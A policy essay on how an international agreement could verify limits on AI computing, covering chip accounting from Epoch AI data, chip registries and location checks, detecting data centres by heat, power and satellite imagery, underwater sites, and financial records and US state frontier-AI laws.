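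That error could hide a slow diversion. An operator who removed 0.2 kg from each batch would take 20 kg in a year, although no single batch would look suspicious. Inspectors therefore test the running total as well as each measurement. A 20 kg loss would probably be detectable despite a random error of 8 kg, but not despite a possible bias of 80 kg, so inspectors also recalibrate instruments, check the balance more often, and use seals and cameras that would reveal a removal without weighing anything.

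Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution because they are separate objects with serial numbers. An inspector who finds 999 of 1,000 registered chips knows that one is missing, and the count can be just as exact for a million chips. Outside analysts have to estimate chip numbers from sales instead. If they divide a company's revenue by an assumed price and that price is wrong, the error in their estimate grows in proportion to sales.

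### Working the subtraction with Epoch's data

The best public figures come from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use its total of 20.2 million chips produced, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese customers as a group and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

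Koopmanschap and Barten call the units "chips", but they are almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's article, drawing mostly on Epoch's data, lists the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers have bought. The list adds up to about 3.2 million physical chips but only 1.16 million H100e, which is close to the 1.12 million in the Chinese category. Nearly half of the physical chips are H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules, and each H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e.

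The 15.7 million figure is also plausible if it is measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI calculates that five American hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch's separate figures for xAI and for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, to the hyperscalers' total gives almost exactly 15.7 million.

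| Owner at the end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese customers, through official sales | 1.12 |
| All others | 3.36 |
| **Total** | **20.2** |

The number of chips an inspector should look for depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the 3.36 million H100e in the last category could be 1.3 million B200s or more than 20 million H20s.

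Most chips in that category probably belong to ordinary businesses. "Neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, may own the majority, and some run projects backed by governments outside the United States. Tesla alone has reported 120,000 H100e. Since 30 April 2026, Epoch has listed smuggled chips separately. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e, which would be about a fifth of the 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unexplained.

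Knowing who owns a chip is also only weak evidence of where it is. Amazon's chips count as traced even if nobody outside Amazon knows which building they are in. Epoch's separate survey of large data centres had identified facilities that house only about 3 million of the 20.2 million, or 15%. A treaty inspector who required an address for every chip would therefore start with about 17 million still to locate.

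These are the latest figures available. Epoch's ownership data ends with 2025 because Epoch did not consider its first-quarter 2026 data final. The stock has surely grown a lot since then, given that Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100e in 2025 as in 2024.

### How errors enter

Epoch estimates Nvidia's production from its revenue. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip types, using hints in Nvidia's earnings commentary, and then divides each type's share by an estimated price. Nvidia has sometimes disclosed shipments directly, which helps Epoch catch mistakes. In January 2026 Epoch found that its code had used higher prices than intended and had therefore undercounted chips. Correcting the prices raised its estimate of H100 and H200 shipments above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Only this comparison showed that the intended prices were too low. Epoch then raised them,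 and the total barely changed, as Epoch AI (2026) explains in its changelog.

Most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The database also leaves out smaller manufacturers, including several Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese makers other than Huawei have supplied about 200,000 H100e. Chips missing from the "produced" term can't appear in the residual, even if someone is hiding them.

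Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips by starting from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and from financial analysts' estimates of how that half divides among them. Epoch then compares each company's implied purchases with its capital spending. The analysts put Meta's share at about 11%, which would mean that Nvidia chips took up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seems unlikely during an AI building boom, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. It also assumes that the largest customers get discounts of 5% to 10%, which gives them 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than they would get at the average price.

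Small changes to these shares have a large effect on the residual. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so one percentage point equals about 130,000 H100e, more than four times the number of H100s needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days.

An honest bookkeeping mistake can distort the residual even more. Until 15 April 2026, Epoch counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". Epoch AI (2026) says that this inflated both "Other" and the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch page from May, so their figures probably include the correction. With the mistake, their residual would have been about 5.5 million H100e instead of 4.5 million, so a 5% error in the total would have become a 22% error in the residual.

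Other errors cancel in the subtraction. In March 2026 Epoch cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, a reduction of roughly 700,000 H100e. Epoch attributes all Trainium chips to Amazon, so the "produced" and "located" terms fell by the same amount and the residual stayed the same. For the same reason, if a company that designs its own chips understated its production, the residual would not change, but an independent count at the factory would catch the understatement.

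Chip retirement is another weak point. Epoch does not explicitly subtract failed chips, reasoning that most of the stock is too new for failures to matter much. That is fair for an estimate of the total, but if 5% of all chips had failed, they would account for another million H100e, over a fifth of the residual. Under an agreement, a party could also claim that missing chips had burnt out. Inspectors would need to see the dead chips, or watch their destruction, before removing those chips from the count.

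The lag between sale and installation also causes some false alarms. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data centre. An inspector who compared sales with installed chips on the same day would count many chips as missing that were still on a lorry or in a warehouse.

### Chips with one owner and another user

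Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so for some leading AI developers, ownership is a very poor guide to the computing they control. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers used at the end of 2025. xAI has been called SpaceXAI since its merger with SpaceX.

| Developer | H100e used (median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
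|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX and outside investors |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used the equivalent of about 2.9 million H100 chips, roughly a seventh of the world's stock, but owned very little of it. An inspector could therefore trace every chip in the world to its owner and still know almost nothing about how much computing power either company can use.

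Estimates of chip use depend on different evidence. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases of capacity mirrored Nvidia's sales (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000.

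The figure for Anthropic is shakier. It relies mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the gap, but the memo may also be biased, since OpenAI was describing a rival to its own investors.

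What counts as "use" is also unclear. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and the compute this takes could equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's own. OpenAI may be unable to divert those chips to research, so it makes sense for a regulator worried about training to leave them out. They should probably count toward a limit on how widely a model is deployed.

For China, rented computing may be nearly as large as the computing its companies officially own. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e in total, about a seventh of the world's stock, while Epoch estimates that Chinese customers own just over 5%. The chips abroad are mostly in Southeast Asia, and the largest uncertainty is about a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves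 Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chip accounting already lists such chips under their legal owners, so a search for missing chips would not find them.

The estimate's author assigned a range to each known project, added a multiplier for undiscovered ones, and ran a simulation that drew values from these ranges. A colleague, working independently from what China's models need for training and use, also arrived at about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten. It asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese customers, and none would say.

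Communication delays seem unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using the chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk also suggests they would. Training needs fast connections among the chips in a cluster, but the engineers who start and monitor the run can be on another continent.

The obvious remedy is to require cloud companies to identify their customers and report large users. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024, and ChinaTalk wants the government to adopt it. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include reports on how chips are used, but only two require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

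### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and the parties would update it after every sale or move. It would replace estimates based on revenue with a count of individual chips. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without inspections, a registry depends on manufacturers to enter every chip they make.

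Inspectors could check a registry by visiting data centres, which Scher and Thiergart say could begin immediately if governments granted access. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They would need to examine only a random sample of the chips to catch quite small losses. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, the chance that 300 chips chosen at random from the registry are all in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking 300 serial numbers would therefore reveal the loss about 95% of the time.

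That calculation assumes each serial number belongs to only one chip. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen cites reporting that smugglers copied serial numbers onto other servers before an inspection. Surprise inspections would leave less time for this, and inspectors could have the chip produce a cryptographic proof of its identity instead of reading its label.

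The same kind of proof can also be used to check a chip's location remotely. Each chip holds a secret key, and only a device with that key can correctly answer a challenge from a trusted server, which measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must have come from at most 1,500 km away. A server in Singapore that received such an answer could rule out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look closer. Network congestion can also cause delays, so a slow answer proves much less than a fast one.

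The method's weak point is the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could put it in another device near the server and have that device answer while the real chip worked elsewhere. Chips would need better protection against tampering, especially if the adversary is a state. Otherwise the method should suit a wary government, because it needs no site visits and can reveal only the general area in which a chip sits. It does not identify the person using the chip, so it would not solve the problem of rentals.

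Location checks are closer to practical use than most verification methods, but governments cannot yet rely on them. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require such checks on exported advanced chips. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing optional software for data-centre operators to monitor their chips. The software may help honest companies keep track of their chips, but smugglers would not install it because it is optional.

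A registry and location checks both work best for new chips. If inspectors had tracked all production from the end of 2025, the 4.5 million H100e outside Epoch's list of named owners would have been 22% of the stock on the first day. That share would fall to 7.5% once the stock reached 60 million H100e, provided no tracked chips leaked. But the old chips could still train models until they wore out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most owners to declare their existing chips when they join an agreement. Inspectors would have to find the rest by other means, such as informants, sales records, or searches for the buildings that house them.

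## The case for looking for buildings, power and heat

Chips that never entered a registry still need a building, electricity and cooling. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre that draws 100 MW has to release about 100 MW of heat while it runs. An outsider can look for that heat without the owner's cooperation.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that the largest sites are very hard to hide. Its example is Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. The site covers 3.5 square kilometres, had around 3,000 people working there in July 2025, and will need about as much electricity as the city of Seattle when complete. Epoch AI thinks a project on this scale would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, to which people often compare AI development.

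AI data centres are easy to spot partly because their chips are packed so closely together. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres. Fans and ordinary air conditioning can't remove that much heat, so a liquid carries it from the chips to large chillers or cooling towers, which release it outdoors.

Electricity supply narrows the search further, because few countries could add the load of the largest data centres unnoticed. The largest planned site that Epoch knew of, one of Microsoft's Fairwater data centres, would need 3.3 GW, which is about 0.5% of the power generated in the United States but 9% of that generated in Britain.

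The argument also gets stronger as the leading developers grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A developer could split a training run over several smaller sites, as Scher and Thiergart fear, but Epoch expects most companies to keep training in single data centres for now because those are growing fast enough. That forecast is about companies that want to keep costs down, and a state trying to hide a training run might accept the extra cost of splitting it.

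### What an outsider can see

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling units, backup diesel generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units look like rectangular boxes with fans on top and stand around the building or on its roof. The generators usually form a row along one side. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. In China, a building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of it remain visible.

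Ordinary satellite images show what a company has built, but usually not whether it is running. Infrared images can help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre in use may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, advertises them in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* to investors who want to know when a data centre starts operating. As a demonstration, SatVu (2025) published an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and said that it revealed activity in the cooling systems and substations. Thermal images can show that machines are running, but a bitcoin mine and an AI data centre can look much the same in them.

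Permits can provide details that images don't show. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and their capacity. It may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Backup generator capacity often matches a site's peak power demand, but at some of the largest AI data centres it covers much less, so an analyst who relied on it alone could underestimate the site's demand.

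A permit file also describes a company's stated plans, which may differ from what it does. An analyst who relied on xAI's application in Memphis would have missed more than half of the turbines there. The choice of jurisdiction can matter too. Epoch's researchers, quoted by TechSpot, say xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 in Mississippi "possibly to obtain faster regulatory approval".

Pollution limits are an especially poor guide to a data centre's size. Under Title V of the US Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements. Epoch AI estimates that diesel generators for a gigawatt-scale site could reach that limit within a few hours. The same generators would stay below it if they ran only in brief emergencies, so a very large data centre can have a permit that allows only a small amount of pollution.

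### From fans to chips

To turn these observations into an estimate of computing power, Epoch begins with the cooling equipment. It collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate of the power used by the computing equipment ("IT power") is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

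The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Most cases are less clear. The product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice the model's estimate. In practice, Epoch's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of figures from other evidence, but Epoch adjusted the model using some of the same data, so the comparison is not an independent test. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW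 for a single building, which was clearly too much for its size.

More evidence helps when it comes from separate sources. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building at Stargate Abilene, based variously on reported capacity, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

How much computing power a site gets from each megawatt depends on its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e, while Colossus 2 has 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e. By these estimates, Colossus 2 has 36% more computing capacity with 9% less power. When Epoch doesn't know the chip type, it infers the type from the chips the owner is known to have and the date the site opened. An inspector who found an undeclared building might not know who owned it, and would then have to accept a much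 wider range of estimates.

Chip replacements are also hard to see from outside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 H100e and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds and computing capacity by a factor of 4.5. Counting cooling fans would reveal the growth in power but miss most of the growth in computing, which would come from more efficient chips.

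### What Epoch's coverage measures

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% for the share of AI chips in known data centres is now well out of date. It appears to date from November 2025, when Epoch AI launched its database with 13 large American sites, as described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the database had 86 sites and covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity. The estimate for 6 November is 45%, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%, and a later version lists 96 sites. Even at 45%, more than half of the world's capacity would still be missing from the database.

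Most of that capacity is probably not hidden. Epoch concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. It has not looked at many data centres below 100 MW. Epoch is extending its coverage abroad, and in November it estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had a capacity of about 78,000 H100e, or 7% of that of Colossus 2.

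Epoch usually learns about a data centre from company announcements, news, social media or other databases, and then uses satellite images to locate and measure it, so the growth in its coverage doesn't prove that satellites can find secret sites. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, Epoch searched Madison County, saw freshly cleared land with buildings on it, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch sometimes finds a site by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in the New Albany Business Park, it came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

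The Mississippi search also showed that cooling equipment is not always a reliable way to identify an AI data centre. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but it has no obvious fans outside. Epoch could recognise the buildings because Amazon uses the same design elsewhere, a comparison that would not be possible for a one-off design. Epoch expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but for now they are an exception to the rule that large AI data centres are easy to identify.

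### How small a site can be and still stand out

A fairer test of detection is to give a program satellite images and see which data centres it recognises. The researcher Joshua Clymer published such a program, *Data Center Classifier*, in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

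This result supports the claim that large sites are visible, but it is weaker evidence about small ones. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. A program can also find every data centre by flagging many ordinary buildings too, so its hit rate has to be read together with its false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites.

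Data centres are likely to be harder to detect below about 10 MW, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, because cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre typically has one or the other but occupies only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

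A site with 1,000 H100e needs about 1 MW and can use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or the ground, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too. A data centre with 100 H100e doesn't need chillers. It fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures than satellites, but they too can photograph only the outside, and a state can close its airspace to them.

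The last column of the table assumes 40% utilisation, as in the earlier conversions.

| Capacity | Power | Cooling visible outside | Operations possible in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

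Whether satellites are good enough therefore depends on the limit being enforced. The highest limit among the treaty proposals is 10^27 FLOP. A training run of that size would need about 290 MW to finish in 100 days, far more than any site Clymer's program missed. A run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need 3 MW to finish in the same time, almost the same as the largest site the program missed. The strictest proposal bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a run of that size would need only about 290 H100s to finish in the same time. All of these runs would need less power if they took longer.

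The smallest visible site will also hold more computing each year. In Epoch AI's data, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten, so computing capacity per megawatt doubles about every two years. If that continues, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold 20,000 in two years without looking any different. Satellites could become less useful for enforcing a fixed limit on computing, even as they get better at finding the largest developers.

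### Electricity records and sites with their own power

Electricity records offer another way to search, because a data centre's demand stays nearly flat while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. However, many other customers have the same flat demand. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated with 70% confidence that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. That range was probably too low even then, because it missed some company-owned and Chinese facilities. US officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night.

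Inspectors could still work through a list of that length, but the list quickly becomes much longer below 10 MW. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 MW. The number above 1 MW must lie between that estimate and the one for 10 MW, so it could be anywhere from about 1,300 to 30,000. At 0.1 MW, an AI data centre also resembles ordinary businesses that refrigerate food or stay open all night, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers.

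Utility records have a more basic limitation under a treaty, because inspectors would need help from utilities in the country they suspected. A site that generates its own electricity would not appear in those records. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power could make this arrangement seem normal. However, generating power on site may give inspectors more to find by other means, because gas turbines release heat and need fuel. In Memphis, aerial photographs and thermal images showed the turbines more clearly than anything else.

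Searching for a site's communications looks less promising. The chips in a training cluster exchange huge amounts of data, but over the building's internal network, where outsiders can't observe it. Sensors for vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions can help with underground sites, which cameras can't capture. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use such methods to detect underground construction. The sensors have to be close to the target, so they are better for checking a suspected location than for searching a whole country.

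### Data centres on the seabed

Seawater could absorb the heat that reveals a data centre on land. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could do a training run on 100,000 H100 equivalents underwater, and whether anyone would notice. They found it would be possible but very difficult, and that the best chance of detecting it would come during construction and maintenance.

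Companies have put computers on the seabed, but on a far smaller scale than a large AI cluster would need. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The cylinder used only 240 kW and contained no AI chips, and Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial modules off Hainan, at a depth of about 35 metres. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 MW, or 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each.

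Undersea cables can easily carry that much power, and cooling is the one thing that is simpler underwater. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions occurred 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many common faults require someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand, but a sealed capsule must be brought to the surface before anyone can open it. A state could work around the faults by installing a lot of spare equipment, but this would take considerable money and time.

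Once such a cluster was running, infrared satellites would probably miss it. The temperature increase depends on how much water carries the heat away:

temperature increase = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth of mixing)

If 200 MW of heat mixes into the sea across a width of 100 metres and through 10 metres of water, a current of 0.17 metres per second would keep the temperature increase to about 0.3 °C. That is within the sea's natural variation, and most coastal currents are faster. Satellites would be more likely to detect the heat in a lake or sheltered inlet, where Teague and colleagues calculate an increase of about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer when only the top layer mixes.

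The transformers in the capsules would also hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz. Underwater microphones might detect the hum from 5 to 20 km away, although ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 km from its coast, so inspectors would probably have to place the microphones inside it. Small robotic submarines could then image the capsules with sonar. Teague and colleagues therefore want an agreement to authorise both methods in advance.

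Construction is much easier to observe. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that a large cluster would need. Satellites can follow these ships even if they switch off their tracking transponders, and can watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. Satellites would miss construction that a state finished before monitoring began, but frequent repairs would probably keep bringing ships back to the site.

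Teague and colleagues consider an underground data centre, or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building, a more likely way to break a treaty than an underwater one, because technicians could reach the chips and deliveries would look routine. This is a judgement, since their calculations cover only the underwater case, but it seems right. If so, the hardest site to find may be one that satellites photograph regularly and analysts mistake for a factory. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply data centres, since a disguised site would still need specialised equipment besides its chips. They consider satellite and infrared images most useful alongside inspections, which could establish what a suspicious building contains.

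## The case for following the money

Someone still has to pay for a data centre disguised as a factory, and each payment leaves a record with the buyer, the seller and usually a bank. Governments can regulate every developer that earns or spends more than a set amount, however much computation goes into any one model. They can also search accounts, loans and contracts for signs of undeclared computing power.

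### Duties set by the size of the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should apply to a developer as a whole once it spends enough on AI. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they note that a legislature could count spending on computing alone.

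Their main evidence against a training threshold is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet OpenAI almost certainly trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations. A spending test would have covered OpenAI that year whatever the size of its models, since its research computing alone cost about $5 billion. Such a test would also cover risks that do not come from any particular model, such as a developer that guards a powerful algorithm badly or fails to vet new employees.

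Spending is harder to redefine than training computation because a company's total spending includes computation that may or may not count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether computation counts twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and what counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. These questions don't affect a spending test because the company paid for all of the computation. Auditors and tax inspectors also check spending for their own reasons. US companies have a reason not to relabel research as something else, since they may lose part of their research tax credit.

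The test still needs a boundary between research and everything else. Suppose a developer pays $3 billion a year for chips that train models at some hours and serve customers at others. The law applies if the developer assigns 35% of that cost to research, or $1.05 billion, but not if it assigns 33%, or $990 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold. An auditor would struggle to prove which share is right. But adjusting the share in this way helps only companies near the threshold. OpenAI would have had to relabel four-fifths of its research computing in 2024 to get below $1 billion.

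Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold roughly corresponds to the usual training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If a developer spent $1 billion entirely on computing and devoted 10% to 23% of it to final training runs, as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, it would spend about $100 million to $230 million on those runs. At $125 million for 10^26 FLOP, that would buy 0.8 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. However, a company that copies a leader's methods could complete a 10^26 FLOP run for $125 million, an eighth of the spending threshold.

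### Why three states chose revenue

American state legislatures have moved away from using spending to decide which AI developers a law covers. New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers based on their spending on computing, but an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, although Illinois delays its main requirements for large developers until 2028.

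| Rule | Developers it singles out |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over $100 million of computing to train one model |
| New York's RAISE Act, original version | Over $5 million of computing for one frontier model and over $100 million in total |
| California's SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Over $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Over $1 billion of AI research spending last year, or planned this year |

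The three revenue laws also require that the developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Among developers that meet this test, revenue separates the "large" ones from the rest. The revenue threshold is partly a political compromise. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists its increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns.

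Revenue is easy to look up, but it has little to do with AI. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written while the bill was pending, notes that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospitals and retailers. Any of them would become a large developer by training one frontier model, while a start-up with less revenue that trained the same model would not. The essay opposes most of the bill, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's model any safer, so the objection holds even for the bill's supporters.

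The obvious gap is a well-funded laboratory that sells little. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 with no product on sale. That would pay for 24 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $125 million each. Such a laboratory would still have some duties if it trained a model above the threshold. Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents and publish a report when it releases a model, according to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

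Only large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A laboratory that releases nothing and has low revenue therefore has to write neither a release report nor a summary of internal risks, even though this is the kind of developer outsiders know least about.

The test also lags behind fast growth. A developer with $50 million of revenue in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording avoids this lag by including planned spending, but it then relies on budgets, which a company can revise.

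Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The definition of "large frontier developer" is meant to cover well-resourced developers, and the department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank is well resourced by any ordinary meaning, and a test that developers could meet through either revenue or spending would include it. But outsiders would find a private company's spending harder to check, and the legislature would have to pass the change.

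### What each financial record reveals

Records differ in how early they appear and who can read them. The table describes the usual position in the United States.

| Record | What it reveals | When | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Total cost of chips, buildings and other long-lived assets | Weeks after each quarter | Anyone, if the company is listed |
| Purchase commitments | Future payments, often as a single sum | Before delivery | Anyone, if the company is listed |
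| Leases not yet begun | Future rent on buildings under construction | Often a year or more before opening | Anyone, if the company is listed |
| Secured loans | Particular machines, sometimes with serial numbers | When the owner borrows | Lenders, and often anyone who searches the registry |
| Land purchases | Location, area and the buyer's legal name | Often years before opening | Anyone who searches county records |
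| Power contracts | Expected demand and starting date | Often years before opening | The utility, and the public if a regulator must approve them |

Capital spending is the easiest figure to find, but it covers different things at each company. Amazon spends more than any other hyperscaler, but a large minority of that goes to warehouses and other retail facilities. Oracle rents its data centres, so the "vast majority" of its spending, it told investors, is on computing equipment. Epoch AI notes that none of the five big companies reports how much it spends on AI chips.

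Commitments give earlier warning than capital spending. Oracle spent about $35 billion of capital in the year to November 2025, and then disclosed another $248 billion of leases that had not begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. Those leases run for 15 to 19 years, so the rent comes to roughly $15 billion a year, but an analyst looking only at capital spending would have missed all of it. However, commitments can fall through. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, and some of those orders were later cancelled or delayed because the racks overheated.

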